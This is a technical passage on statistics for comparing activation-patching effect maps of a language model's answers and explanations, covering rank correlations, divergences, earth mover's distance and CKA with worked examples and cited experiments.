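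Kendall correlation compares cells two at a time. A pair of cells is concordant if the same cell has the higher value in both maps, and discordant if a different cell is higher in each map. The basic formula subtracts the number of discordant pairs from the number of concordant pairs and divides by the total number of pairs. A and G have 36 pairs of cells, of which 8 are concordant, 16 are discordant and 12 have a tie in at least one map, so their correlation is (8 − 16) / 36 = −0.22.

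Ties also distort Kendall's tau. By the basic formula, A has a correlation of only 0.78 with itself, because 8 of its 36 pairs are ties. The usual correction, tau-b, leaves each map's tied pairs out of the denominator. It gives 1 for A with itself and −8 / 28 = −0.29 for A and G.

### Top-k overlap

Another option is top-k overlap, the fraction of the k largest cells that the two maps share. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) defined it in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, after interviewing 25 data scientists about what makes two explanations of a prediction disagree. Twenty-one of them said the set of top features was the most critical information they used.

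The definition ranks features by the absolute size of their effect, so A and −A overlap perfectly even though every effect has the opposite sign. Krishna and colleagues define stricter versions. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both lists, so it is 0 for A and −A. Rank agreement requires the same position in both lists, and signed rank agreement requires the same sign and position.

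The overlap depends heavily on k. For A and G, it is 1 for the single largest cell, 0.33 for the top three and 0.20 for the top five. If k is close to the number of cells, a high overlap is unavoidable. On a dataset about criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Two sets of five out of seven must share at least three, so the overlap can't be below 0.6.

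### Euclidean distance

Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences, √Σ(A − E)². It is zero only if the maps are identical, and it changes whenever the overall size of either map changes. In the example, G, which shares one cell with A, is closer to A (8.9) than 0.1A is (9.2), even though 0.1A is an exact copy of A at a tenth of the strength.

Raw distance is a poor fit for comparing answers with explanations because the explanation map is an average over words. Adding words that the restored states don't affect shrinks the map's values, which changes the distance even if the pattern stays the same.

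Dividing each map by its length first would solve that problem, but the squared distance would then equal 2 − 2 × cosine. It would rank pairs of maps by similarity in the same order as the cosine, so it would add no information.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance

The last two statistics treat a map as a probability distribution. The experimenter divides each cell by the map's total, which makes each cell a share of the whole effect and removes the overall scale. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) does this to compare explanations of image models with a known correct map.

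Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions are from their average. With P and Q for the two normalised maps and M = (P + Q) / 2,

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

A cell where a map's share is zero adds nothing to that map's sum. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A and G each have 40% of their total in the shared cell and 60% in cells where the other map is empty, so their divergence is 0.60.

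Taking the average first avoids a problem with the older Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P log(P / Q), which is infinite if Q is zero anywhere that P is not. Software usually adds a tiny number to prevent this, but the penalty is still huge. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, studied eight statistics on maps of where people look in images. When they used one person's gaze to predict everyone else's, the average KL divergence was 6.19. A uniform map did better, at 2.09, because it had no zeros. Pearson correlation gave the more sensible ranking, with 0.53 for the person and 0 for the uniform map.

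Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if each map were a set of piles of earth:

EMD = minimum of Σ f(i, j) × d(i, j)

Here f(i, j) is the share of the effect moved from cell i to cell j, and d(i, j) is the distance between the two cells. The minimum is taken over all ways of moving the effect that produce the target distribution. If one layer or one token position counts as one step, turning A into G takes an average of 0.80 steps per unit of effect.

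### Why only earth mover's distance credits near misses

Suppose the answer depends only on one token's state at layer 15, and the explanation depends only on the same token's state at layer 16. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream hold much of the same information, so this looks like a near match. But the two maps share no active cell, so the cosine is 0, the top-1 overlap is 0 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1. All three would be the same if the explanation depended on layer 28 instead. The earth mover's distance would be 1 step for layer 16 and 13 steps for layer 28.

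Cosine, correlation, rank and distance statistics match each cell only with its counterpart in the other map. Shuffling the cells of both maps in the same way would therefore leave the scores unchanged, even if layer 15 were no longer beside layer 16. Centered kernel alignment instead compares the similarities among each map's rows, and it would score a map and its copy with the layers reversed as a perfect match.

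In real maps, a strong state often comes with effects in the layers around it, so two maps whose peaks are one layer apart can still overlap somewhat and have a fairly high cosine if the peaks are wide enough. Blurring both maps would increase the overlap, but the experimenter would have to choose the amount of blur. Summing over layers, as Yeo and colleagues do for their position-only score, makes the score insensitive to shifts between layers, however large.

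Earth mover's distance also requires someone to choose how much each step across the map adds to the distance. Layers have a natural order, but adjacent words in a sentence may be unrelated. Turning A into its layer-reversed copy takes 1.20 steps per unit of effect if effect can move between tokens, because the shortest route goes through other tokens. It takes 1.40 if effect can move only between layers of the same token.

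Earth mover's distance also rewards hedging, as Bylinskii and colleagues found with gaze maps. Suppose half of an answer's effect is at layer 5 and half is at layer 25. An explanation that depends only on layer 5 has a distance of 10 from the answer, since half the effect has to move 20 layers. An explanation that depends only on layer 15, where the answer has no effect, also has a distance of 10. The cosine similarity to the answer is 0.71 for the first explanation and 0 for the second.

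### The scores and invariances side by side

This table compares A with each of the five other maps. Kendall's tau is the tau-b version. The last three rows are distances, so lower values mean the maps are more similar.

| Statistic | 0.1A | −A | A + 5 | Layer-reversed A | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | −1 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Pearson | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.41 | 0.33 |
| Spearman | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.41 | −0.26 |
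| Kendall | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Euclidean distance | 9.2 | 20.4 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 8.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | undefined | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0 | undefined | 0.47 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

A statistic is invariant to a change in the data if the change leaves its value the same. In the next table, the first four changes apply to only one map, and the last applies to both.

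| Statistic | Multiply by a positive number | Add a constant | Reverse all signs | Apply any increasing function | Shuffle both maps' cells alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | same | changes | sign flips | changes | same |
| Pearson | same | same | sign flips | changes | same |
| Spearman, Kendall | same | same | sign flips | same | same |
| Top-k overlap (by size) | same | can change | same | can change | same |
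| Euclidean distance | changes | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | same | changes | undefined | changes | same |
| Earth mover's distance | same | changes | undefined | changes | changes |

Adding 5 left top-k overlap unchanged only because A has no negative cells. Adding 5 to a map with cells of −4 and 0 would turn them into 1 and 5, so the larger effect would become the smaller one.

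### Negative effects

The two "undefined" entries in the column for −A arise because effects can be negative but probabilities can't. This is a practical problem because real maps also contain negative cells. Yeo and colleagues found a mean cosine of −0.06 for one model and task, and the cosine of two maps can't be below zero unless at least one has negative cells.

Dividing each map by its total doesn't help, because exact opposites get the same shares. A totals 20 and −A totals −20, so dividing each by its own total gives identical results and a divergence of 0. When positive and negative cells nearly cancel, the total is close to zero and the shares become very large.

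There are several ways to remove the negative values, and they give different results. For example, if the answer map is (0.3, −0.1) and the explanation map is (0.3, 0.1), the second state hurts the answer but helps the explanation, and the cosine of the original maps is 0.80.

- Ignoring the signs makes the maps identical, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.
- Setting negative cells to zero gives a divergence of 0.14.
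- Raising or lowering each map so that its lowest cell is zero puts the whole effect in the first cell of both, and the divergence is 0 again.

Comparing the positive and negative parts separately preserves the signs, but it produces two scores, and the negative score is undefined if a map has no negative cells, as here. Cosine and the correlations handle negative values directly.

### One large cell

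The cosine is a sum over cells, so we can calculate how much each cell contributes. For A and G, the shared cell contributes all of the 0.62. If that cell were 20 instead of 8 in both maps, the cosine would be 0.91 and the Pearson correlation 0.88, although the maps would still differ in every other cell. The Spearman correlation would stay at −0.26 because the cell's rank would not change. Without the shared cell, the cosine would be 0 and the Pearson correlation −0.82.

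A single dimension can also dominate the cosine between hidden states in language models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each of 768 dimensions contributed to the cosine between the states of randomly chosen words. In two layers of XLNet, one dimension accounted for about 99% of the average cosine. When they removed one dimension from a late layer of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

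They also set individual dimensions to zero to see how much the models' predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most to the predictions. This mismatch doesn't carry over to effect maps, where a cell is large because restoring the state changed the output. However, a large cell shared by two effect maps may only reflect the edit that both maps have in common.

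Timkey and van Schijndel largely fixed the problem by standardising each dimension, subtracting its mean across many words and dividing by its standard deviation. Effect maps are harder to standardise because the fifth token of one question doesn't correspond to the fifth token of another.

Replacing values with their ranks is the other common remedy for outliers. Zhelezniak and colleagues point out that even an extreme outlier's rank can't be higher than the number of values. They tested how well rank-based similarity between word vectors matched human ratings. On a set of 3,500 verb pairs, Spearman correlation raised agreement with the ratings from 28.3 to 34.3 on a scale of 100 for GloVe vectors, which contain large outliers. For word2vec vectors, which have milder outliers, it made no real difference (36.0, compared with 36.4 for cosine). They suggest that clipping the extreme values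 may also be acceptable for GloVe.

A large cell can lower the cosine as well as raise it, which may be why Admoni and colleagues found low cosines alongside much higher Spearman correlations. For example, nine of ten tokens might contribute 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 to both the answer and the explanation, while the tenth contributes 28.5 to the answer and −10 to the explanation. The cosine is then 0, because the disagreement about the tenth token cancels the agreement about the other nine, but the Spearman correlation is 0.45.

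Admoni and colleagues attribute the narrow range of their cosines to sensitivity to "attribution scale". This must mean the relative sizes of the contributions within each list, because the overall scale has no effect on a cosine. Whether to ignore those sizes depends on whether the largest contribution is an artefact or the main cause of the answer.

### Ranks when most cells are near zero

An effect map can have a thousand cells of which only a few matter. The rest are close to zero, and their order is mostly noise, but Spearman correlation gives that order as much weight as the order of the cells that matter.

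Suppose the answer's map and the explanation's map each have 100 cells. Ten cells have large effects that are identical in both maps, and the other 90 contain small random noise that differs between the maps. The cosine is close to 1, but the Spearman correlation averages only about 0.27 because 90% of the ranks are random.

Setting the 90 noisy cells to zero raises the Spearman correlation to 1, because those cells are then tied in both maps. The score therefore depends on the threshold below which the experimenter treats an effect as noise. Repeating the measurement could help set that threshold, but the exact cut-off would still be a judgement.

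The number of cells that are exactly zero in both maps also affects a rank correlation. Adding 81 such cells to A and G raises their Spearman correlation from −0.26 to 0.17. The maps still differ in the same eight cells, but both now also show no effect in 81 others. Yeo and colleagues leave out the positions before the first edited token, where every effect is zero. Including those positions would change a rank correlation but not the cosine.

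One response is to rank only selected cells, just as Krishna and colleagues define their rank correlation over a set of features that the user cares about. For effect maps, this set is difficult to choose. Taking every cell that is large in at least one map selects for disagreement, because a cell that is large in only one map will rank near the bottom of the other. This is why A and G get a negative score on the nine original cells. Taking only cells that are large in both maps hides the disagreement, and for A and G it leaves a single cell, which is too few to compute a rank correlation.

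Top-k overlap avoids most of the noise by ignoring everything outside the top k. But if k is larger than the number of real effects, noise fills the remaining places. The score is also unstable when several cells near the cut-off have nearly equal effects, because a tiny change can swap one for another.

### The order of averaging

The experimenter can combine the maps of an explanation's words before or after comparing them with the answer map, and the order matters.

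Take an answer map with two cells, (1, 0), and an explanation of two words. The first word's map is (0.9, 0) and the second's is (0, 0.1). There are three obvious ways to get one cosine:

- Average the raw maps first. The result is (0.45, 0.05), and its cosine with the answer map is 0.99.
- Divide each word's map by its total and then average. The maps become (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the cosine is 0.71.
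- Compare each word with the answer separately and then average the scores. The cosines are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.50.

CaF uses the raw average, so words with large effects dominate it. Parcalabescu and Frank normalise before averaging in CC-SHAP, so every word has the same total weight.

Both raw and normalised averages have drawbacks. In the earlier example, "It is a French landmark", the word "French" supplied 0.34 of the total effect of 0.40 in the cell for "Eiffel Tower". A raw average preserves that emphasis, whereas normalising would give "is" and "a" as much weight as "French", even if their small effects were mostly noise. But a word that supplies the reason can have little influence on a raw average if the model was already likely to write it.

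Admoni and colleagues avoid the averaging step by computing one set of attributions for the log-probability of the whole explanation. The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the patching equivalent would be to measure effects in log-probability and add up the raw maps. Words with large changes in log-probability would still dominate the sum, but they would not always be the words with large changes in probability.

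### When size should count

An effect map has an overall strength, and each cell has a size relative to the others. Cosine and Pearson correlation discard the overall strength and keep the relative sizes, while rank correlations discard both.

It is reasonable to discard overall strength when the two maps are on different scales. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that importance values from different explanation methods were not directly comparable. The answer and explanation maps come from the same method, but one describes a single token and the other an average over a sentence, so their overall strengths are hard to compare too.

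The case for discarding relative sizes is weaker. Akhavan Rahnama argues that rank correlation may suit tables of data, because users usually see the features as a sorted list, and suggests that the cosine may suit text and images better. The reason given for tables doesn't apply to effect maps, since nobody reads them as sorted lists. Suppose the answer map is (0.60, 0.02, 0.01) and the explanation map is (0.21, 0.20, 0.19). The order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1, even though the answer depends almost entirely on one state and the explanation depends about equally on three. The cosine is 0.63, which reflects this difference.

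Cosine also ignores the overall strength of the effects, which can matter. A model might give an explanation like "This is the best option based on the information provided", which it could write about nearly any question. Restoring the original states would barely change the probability of those words, so every effect would be tiny. If these effects happened to follow the same pattern as the answer map, the cosine would still be close to 1. The ratio of the two maps' lengths would reveal the problem, if the experimenter accounts for the shrinkage caused by averaging over words.

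## What CKA and related statistics do to an effect map

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar the rows of each map are to one another, then compares the two patterns of similarity. It never compares a cell directly with its counterpart. Researchers widely use it to compare the hidden states of neural networks, which makes it an obvious candidate for comparing effect maps. But it is insensitive to several differences that matter in an effect map, and it can give high scores to pure noise.

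### Computing CKA from Gram matrices

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced linear CKA, the usual version. Linear CKA compares two tables with the same number of rows. For now, the rows are token positions and the columns are layers.

1. Subtract each column's mean from that column.
2. Within each table, take the dot product of every row with every row, including itself. With n rows this gives an n × n table, called a Gram matrix.
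3. Take the cosine between the two Gram matrices.

With K and L for the Gram matrices,

CKA = Σ(K × L) / (√ΣK² × √ΣL²)

For the example maps A and G, which share only their largest cell, the Gram matrices are:

```
K (from A) =   36.4  -14.2  -22.2
              -14.2    7.1    7.1
              -22.2    7.1   15.1

L (from G) =   24.9   -9.8  -15.1
               -9.8    7.6    2.2
              -15.1    2.2   12.9
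```

The products of matching entries sum to 2,137, and the denominator is 2,157, so the CKA is 0.99. In both maps the first position has much larger effects than the other two, and that contrast dominates both Gram matrices. The layers at which the effects occur have almost no influence on the score.

Kornblith and colleagues show that the same numerator equals the sum of the squared dot products between every column of one centred map and every column of the other. So CKA compares layer 1 of the answer map with every layer of the explanation map, not just with layer 1. Squaring removes the signs, so linear CKA runs from 0 to 1. Statisticians knew the same quantity decades earlier as the RV coefficient.

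### Representational similarity analysis and Procrustes distance

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and follows the same plan, but uses distances. The experimenter computes the distance between every pair of rows in each table, then takes the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances.

Three positions give only three pairs. The Euclidean distances between the rows of A are 8.5, 9.8 and 2.8, and those for G are 7.2, 8.2 and 4.0. Both lists rank the pairs in the same order, so the RSA score is 1. Another common choice is correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between two rows. It gives the same two maps an RSA score of 0. Three pairs are far too few for a serious comparison, but the example shows how much the score can depend on the choice of distance.

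Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) note in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA with an extra centring step.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance takes a different approach. It rotates one table until it is as close as possible to the other, and then measures the Euclidean distance that remains:

distance = minimum over Q of √Σ(X − YQ)²

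Here Q is an orthogonal matrix. Multiplying by it replaces each column with a weighted mixture of the columns and keeps all distances between rows the same. Reordering the columns and reversing their signs are special cases. After centring, A and G are 8.5 apart, and the best rotation reduces this distance to 1.6.

The table gives A's scores against the same five maps as before. Procrustes is a distance, so lower means more similar, and it is the only statistic here that changes with the overall scale.

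| Statistic | 0.1A | −A | A + 5 | Layer-reversed A | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, positions as rows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| CKA, layers as rows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, correlation distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance, centred maps | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

With positions as rows, CKA gives both the sign-flipped map and the layer-reversed map a perfect score of 1. Their cosines were −1 and 0.19, respectively.

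*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) lists RSA as rotation-invariant, while *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) calls it sensitive to rotations. Whether RSA is rotation-invariant depends on which distance it uses. Rotations preserve Euclidean distances, but they can change correlation distances, which involve subtracting each row's mean across the columns.

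### Why these statistics ignore rotations

Researchers developed these methods to compare networks whose neurons don't correspond, a problem that effect maps don't have. If two networks learn the same task from different random starting points, neuron 5 in one has no particular relation to neuron 5 in the other. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this lack of correspondence as a key challenge in analysing hidden representations. The networks do share their inputs, so the experimenter makes each input a row and each neuron a column, and checks whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other.

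A statistic for this job must not depend on the order of the columns. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should also be unaffected by rotations, partly because rotating the inputs doesn't change how a simple linear network learns. They tested the idea on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting points, matching each layer of one network to the most similar layer in another. The match was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, but at most 15.1% of the time with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older family of methods.

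Basic CCA ignores more differences than CKA does, because any reversible linear mixing of the columns leaves it unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a statistic with this property can't distinguish between tables that have at least as many columns as rows, provided the rows are linearly independent. An effect map with 30 rows for positions and 46 columns for layers meets the size condition, so CCA would be useless for it.

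The answer map and the explanation map come from the same model, so layer 15 is the same layer in both. A rotation that mixes layer 5 with layer 20 destroys information about where the effects occur, but a rotation-invariant statistic gives the same score before and after it. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino call rotation invariance "a fundamental desideratum of any similarity measure", which is reasonable when comparing sets of neurons that have no one-to-one match.

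Suppose the answer depends on a single token's state at layer 2, and the explanation depends on the same token's state at layer 25. The cosine between their effect maps is 0, but CKA with positions as rows is 1. If the explanation depended on a different token, CKA would be 1/(n − 1)², where n is the number of positions, or about 0.001 for 30 positions. CKA computed this way is therefore very sensitive to which token matters but not at all sensitive to which layer does.

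This is a serious problem for maps made by activation patching, because the answer and explanation maps share an edit, which can make the same token dominate both. CKA will then be close to 1 even if the effects occur at completely different layers.

CKA also discards each layer's average effect, because it subtracts a separate mean from each layer's column. If restoring layer 10 has the same effect at every position, this centring removes that effect entirely. Pearson correlation subtracts a single mean from the whole map.

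*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a possible defence of rotation-invariant statistics, but its proof does not carry over to effect maps. The paper distinguishes weak alignment, where a linear map (plus a constant) turns one network's states into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual neurons match up. It proves that for networks with no spare capacity on a hard enough task, weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one. If something similar held for effect maps, ignoring rotations would lose little information. However, the proof relies on how each neuron's output passes through a nonlinear function to the next layer. The columns of an effect map are layers, and nothing comparable constrains them. Even strong alignment allows the neurons to be in a different order, which is too lenient for a map whose columns have a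 fixed meaning.

CKA would make more sense for comparing maps from two models with different numbers of layers, since their cells don't correspond. Even then, both models would have to split the text into the same tokens, so that the rows matched.

### Choosing the rows

The rows in the CKA formula can be either positions or layers. If they are positions, CKA measures whether tokens with similar effects in the answer map also have similar effects in the explanation map. If they are layers, it measures the same thing for layers, and the score no longer depends on which tokens the effects belong to.

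Switching to layers as rows lowers the CKA between A and G from 0.99 to 0.34, but it barely helps with the layer-reversed map, which still scores 0.97. Reversing three layers swaps the first and last, which doesn't change how much they differ. These are the most different pair of layers in A, so the reversal preserves most of the pattern of differences between layers.

Using layers as rows has another drawback. Neighbouring layers overlap, so neighbouring rows will tend to be alike in both maps, which would raise CKA whether or not the explanation is faithful.

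The experimenter could also flatten each map into a single column, with one row per cell. CKA then equals the squared Pearson correlation, which is 0.11 for A and G. So the same two maps can have a CKA of 0.99, 0.34 or 0.11, depending on how the experimenter arranges the cells.

### One table for many questions

CKA was originally used to compare two tables with one row per input. Here, each table would have one row per question, with the answers' effects in one table and the explanations' effects in the other. Questions differ in length, so the columns would have to be something every question has, such as the total effect at each layer.

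This arrangement gives one score for the whole dataset, so it can't identify which explanations are unfaithful. The score can also be high when no explanation matches its answer. Suppose half of the answers depend only on layer 10 and the other half only on layer 20, while each explanation depends only on the layer that its answer doesn't use. Every explanation then has a cosine of 0 with its own answer, but CKA is 1 because the questions fall into the same two groups in both tables.

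CKA can also be undefined when every answer map matches its explanation map perfectly. If every question produced the same pair of identical maps, centring would reduce both tables to zeros.

### Why noise gets a high score

Two unrelated tables have a nonzero CKA, even if both contain only independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, each with n rows and d columns.

Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is a row's dot product with itself. This is a sum of d squares, and it averages about d. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products of unrelated numbers, so it averages about zero, but its square averages about d.

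- In Σ(K × L), each of the n diagonal entries contributes about d², and the other products cancel out on average. The total is about nd².
- In ΣK², the diagonal again contributes about nd². The roughly n² other entries contribute about d each, so the total is about nd² + n²d = nd(n + d). The same holds for ΣL².

Dividing one by the other gives

chance CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

Accounting for the centring exactly changes the factor n in front of both totals to n − 1, which cancels in the ratio. The result is still approximate because it uses the ratio of the averages, which differs slightly from the average of the ratio. Murphy and colleagues quote a formula from earlier work that gives nearly the same values.

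For a question with 30 token positions, two maps of pure noise would have a CKA of about 26 / 56 = 0.46 in Gemma 2's 2B model, which has 26 layers, and 46 / 76 = 0.61 in the 27B model, which has 46. If researchers used CKA to compare the two models, the larger one could look more self-consistent just because it has more layers. With layers as rows, the CKA of pure noise instead falls from 0.54 in the 2B model to 0.39 in the 27B model.

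*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this inflation grows with the ratio of columns to rows and persists when the two tables share some real signal. Procrustes similarity has the same problem. The inflation comes from the diagonal, and RSA avoids it on average because it uses only pairs of different rows. If you matched the rows of the two maps at random, every pair in one would be equally likely to line up with every pair in the other, so the expected correlation would be zero.

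Real effect maps are not Gaussian noise, and their chance level can be much lower. For any two maps, the average CKA over all possible ways of matching their rows is

√(D(K) × D(L)) / (n − 1), where D(K) = (sum of K's diagonal)² / ΣK²

D measures how many independent patterns the rows contain. It is 1 if a single pattern accounts for everything, and it can't exceed the number of columns. For A and G it is 1.11 and 1.37, which gives an average CKA of 0.62. For two 30-position maps, each dominated by one token, the average is about 0.03. Adjacent layers also often have similar effects, so going from 26 layers to 46 adds fewer than 20 independent columns. The values 0.46 and 0.61 are therefore best read as what very noisy maps would produce.

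Inflation also occurs in practice. Murphy and colleagues used CKA to compare brain recordings of people looking at pictures with the states of two image networks shown the same pictures. They then shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture. With functional MRI, CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than for the shuffled one, and with magnetoencephalography there was no difference.

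*Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports a CKA of 0.98 between blocks of a trained GPT-2 Large and blocks of an untrained GPT-2 Small. A few very large values on the diagonals of the Gram matrices caused the high score.

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, the standard remedy is to remove it. Debiased CKA starts from the Gram matrix, sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts every other entry:

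new K(i, j) = K(i, j) − R(i) / (n − 2) − R(j) / (n − 2) + S / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

Here R(i) is the sum of row i and S is the sum of the whole matrix, both excluding the diagonal. The score is the cosine between the two adjusted matrices, so it can range from −1 to 1, and unrelated tables score about zero on average. Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024 × 1,024 table of random numbers with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. In the brain data, debiased CKA was zero for every shuffled pairing and positive only for correctly paired functional MRI data.

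Debiased CKA needs at least four rows. With three, the adjusted matrices contain only zeros, so A and G have no debiased score. If we add a fourth position with no effect in either map, ordinary CKA is 0.96 and debiased CKA is −0.50.

That drop is too large to trust. Debiasing corrects the average score, but a score from a short prompt is still unreliable because the adjusted matrix has few independent entries. The number is n(n − 3)/2 for n rows, so four rows give only two, and the score can vary widely. Thirty rows give 405, and scores for pairs of Gaussian noise tables would then typically fall within about 0.05 of zero.

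Like ordinary CKA, debiased CKA gives a perfect score when a map is compared with its sign-flipped or layer-reversed copy, as long as the map has enough rows for the score to be defined. It corrects only for the similarity expected between unrelated tables. Two effect maps that share an edit are related, so the edit can still raise their score.

### What counts as bias

CKA can also be biased when the columns are a sample. This happens in neuroscience because researchers can record only some of the neurons in a brain region. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual correction accounts for the sampling of rows but leaves a bias in CKA's denominator when the columns are sampled too. Kang and colleagues found that recording too few neurons makes CKA underestimate the similarity between two whole populations.

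The same CKA value can be too high or too low, depending on what the columns represent. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of Gaussian noise and reaches the same value, d / (n + d), but treats it as an underestimate because it takes the columns to be a sample from an infinite population of neurons. With enough noisy neurons, every input would be equally different from every other input in both systems, so the two patterns of similarity would be identical and the true CKA would be 1.

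The first reading is the relevant one for effect maps, because an experimenter who patches every layer of a 26-layer model has not sampled the layers from a larger set. If two maps of pure noise score 0.46, that score is too high for a measure of faithfulness.

### Centered kernel distance

Xiong and colleagues also prove that no correction can remove the bias from CKA completely when neurons are sampled. Their proof uses a simple case with two possible response patterns. Every neuron in the first system follows pattern 1. In the second system, each neuron follows pattern 1 with probability p and pattern 2 otherwise. The true CKA is

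p / √(2p² − 2p + 1)

An experimenter who records N neurons from the second system learns only how many of them follow pattern 1. The average of any estimate computed from that count is a polynomial in p. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so no such estimate can match it on average over any range of p. The same is true of the squared Procrustes distance.

The alternative they study, centered kernel distance (CKD), measures the Euclidean distance between the two Gram matrices instead of the cosine. For complete tables of the same size,

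CKD = √Σ(K − L)² / (n × d)

In the two-pattern case the squared distance is 2(1 − p)², a polynomial in p. Xiong and colleagues give an unbiased estimator for the general case. It avoids bias by skipping every term in which the same input or the same neuron appears twice. Its variance shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are.

They don't recommend CKD over other measures in general, and its main advantage hardly applies to effect maps, where the layers are not a sample. CKD also ignores rotations, so it is 0 for both the sign-flipped and the layer-reversed copies of A.

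Unlike CKA, CKD depends on the overall scale of each table. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may not want this. CKD is 2.0 between A and G but 6.1 between A and 0.1A. As with plain Euclidean distance, the difference in strength between answer maps and explanation maps could easily dominate the result. Rescaling both maps to the same length first would solve this but would bring back the kind of ratio that makes CKA impossible to estimate without bias.

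## Experiments on statistics for comparing attribution maps

The closest experimental evidence on how these statistics behave comes from input-attribution maps, which give one importance score to each word of a text or each pixel of an image. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used image classifiers or small text classifiers. In several, the conclusion depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores or on how much weight they gave to unimportant words.

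### Keeping or dropping the signs

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether popular attribution methods depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and compared each image's attribution map before and after. If a method reflects what the network learned, its map should change a lot.

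The experiments used four measures of similarity: Spearman correlation of the signed scores, Spearman correlation of their absolute values, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and a correlation between summaries of the edges in each map.

The statistics gave opposite answers for two of the methods, gradient-times-input and the closely related integrated gradients. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's value by the output's sensitivity to that pixel. For both methods, the signed Spearman correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the other three statistics stayed high. Depending on the statistic, the same maps could therefore be evidence that a method uses the learned weights or that it largely ignores them.

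The likely cause is that both maps multiply the gradient by the same image. Suppose four pixels have values 9, 6, 3 and 1, and each network's gradient at each pixel is either 1 or −1. The maps might be (9, −6, 3, −1) and (−9, −6, 3, 1). Their absolute values are identical, so the absolute Spearman correlation is 1, but the signed one is −0.2. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying a fixed image by random vectors in place of gradients, and found that the image's structure dominated the result.

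Keeping the signs would not reveal the influence of the edit that an answer map and an explanation map share. In the image experiment, the shared part cancelled out because its signs were random, but the effects of restoring an edited token are mostly positive in both maps.

Blank pixels are another reason for high absolute correlations. *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, looked at what happens to Spearman correlation when many cells are zero in both maps. It used pairs of random positive vectors with 784 entries, the size of an image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When half of the entries were zero in both vectors, the correlation was above 0.8, even though the other half were unrelated. For large maps the expected value is

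3k / (3k + (1 − k)²)

where k is the fraction of cells that are zero in both. This gives 0.86 for k = 0.5 and over 0.99 for k = 0.9.

The formula assumes that all nonzero scores are positive. If positive and negative scores are equally common, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking and the expected correlation is zero. Effect maps are mostly positive, so even signed maps are closer to the first case. The note recommends comparing only the pixels that differ from the blank baseline image, which reduced the correlation for a randomised network from nearly 1 to about 0.4.

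Adebayo and colleagues also compared the gradient maps of 50 images to maps of random noise, and all four statistics were within 0.002 of zero. That baseline was too easy to beat, because a noise map contains nothing from the image. Two maps of the same image could still score high entirely because they share an input.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, an uninformative random map gives the lowest expected SSIM. Attribution methods with noisy maps can therefore score best on the randomisation test. Low similarity between an answer map and an explanation map is ambiguous for the same reason, since it could come from noise rather than a real difference in causal effects.

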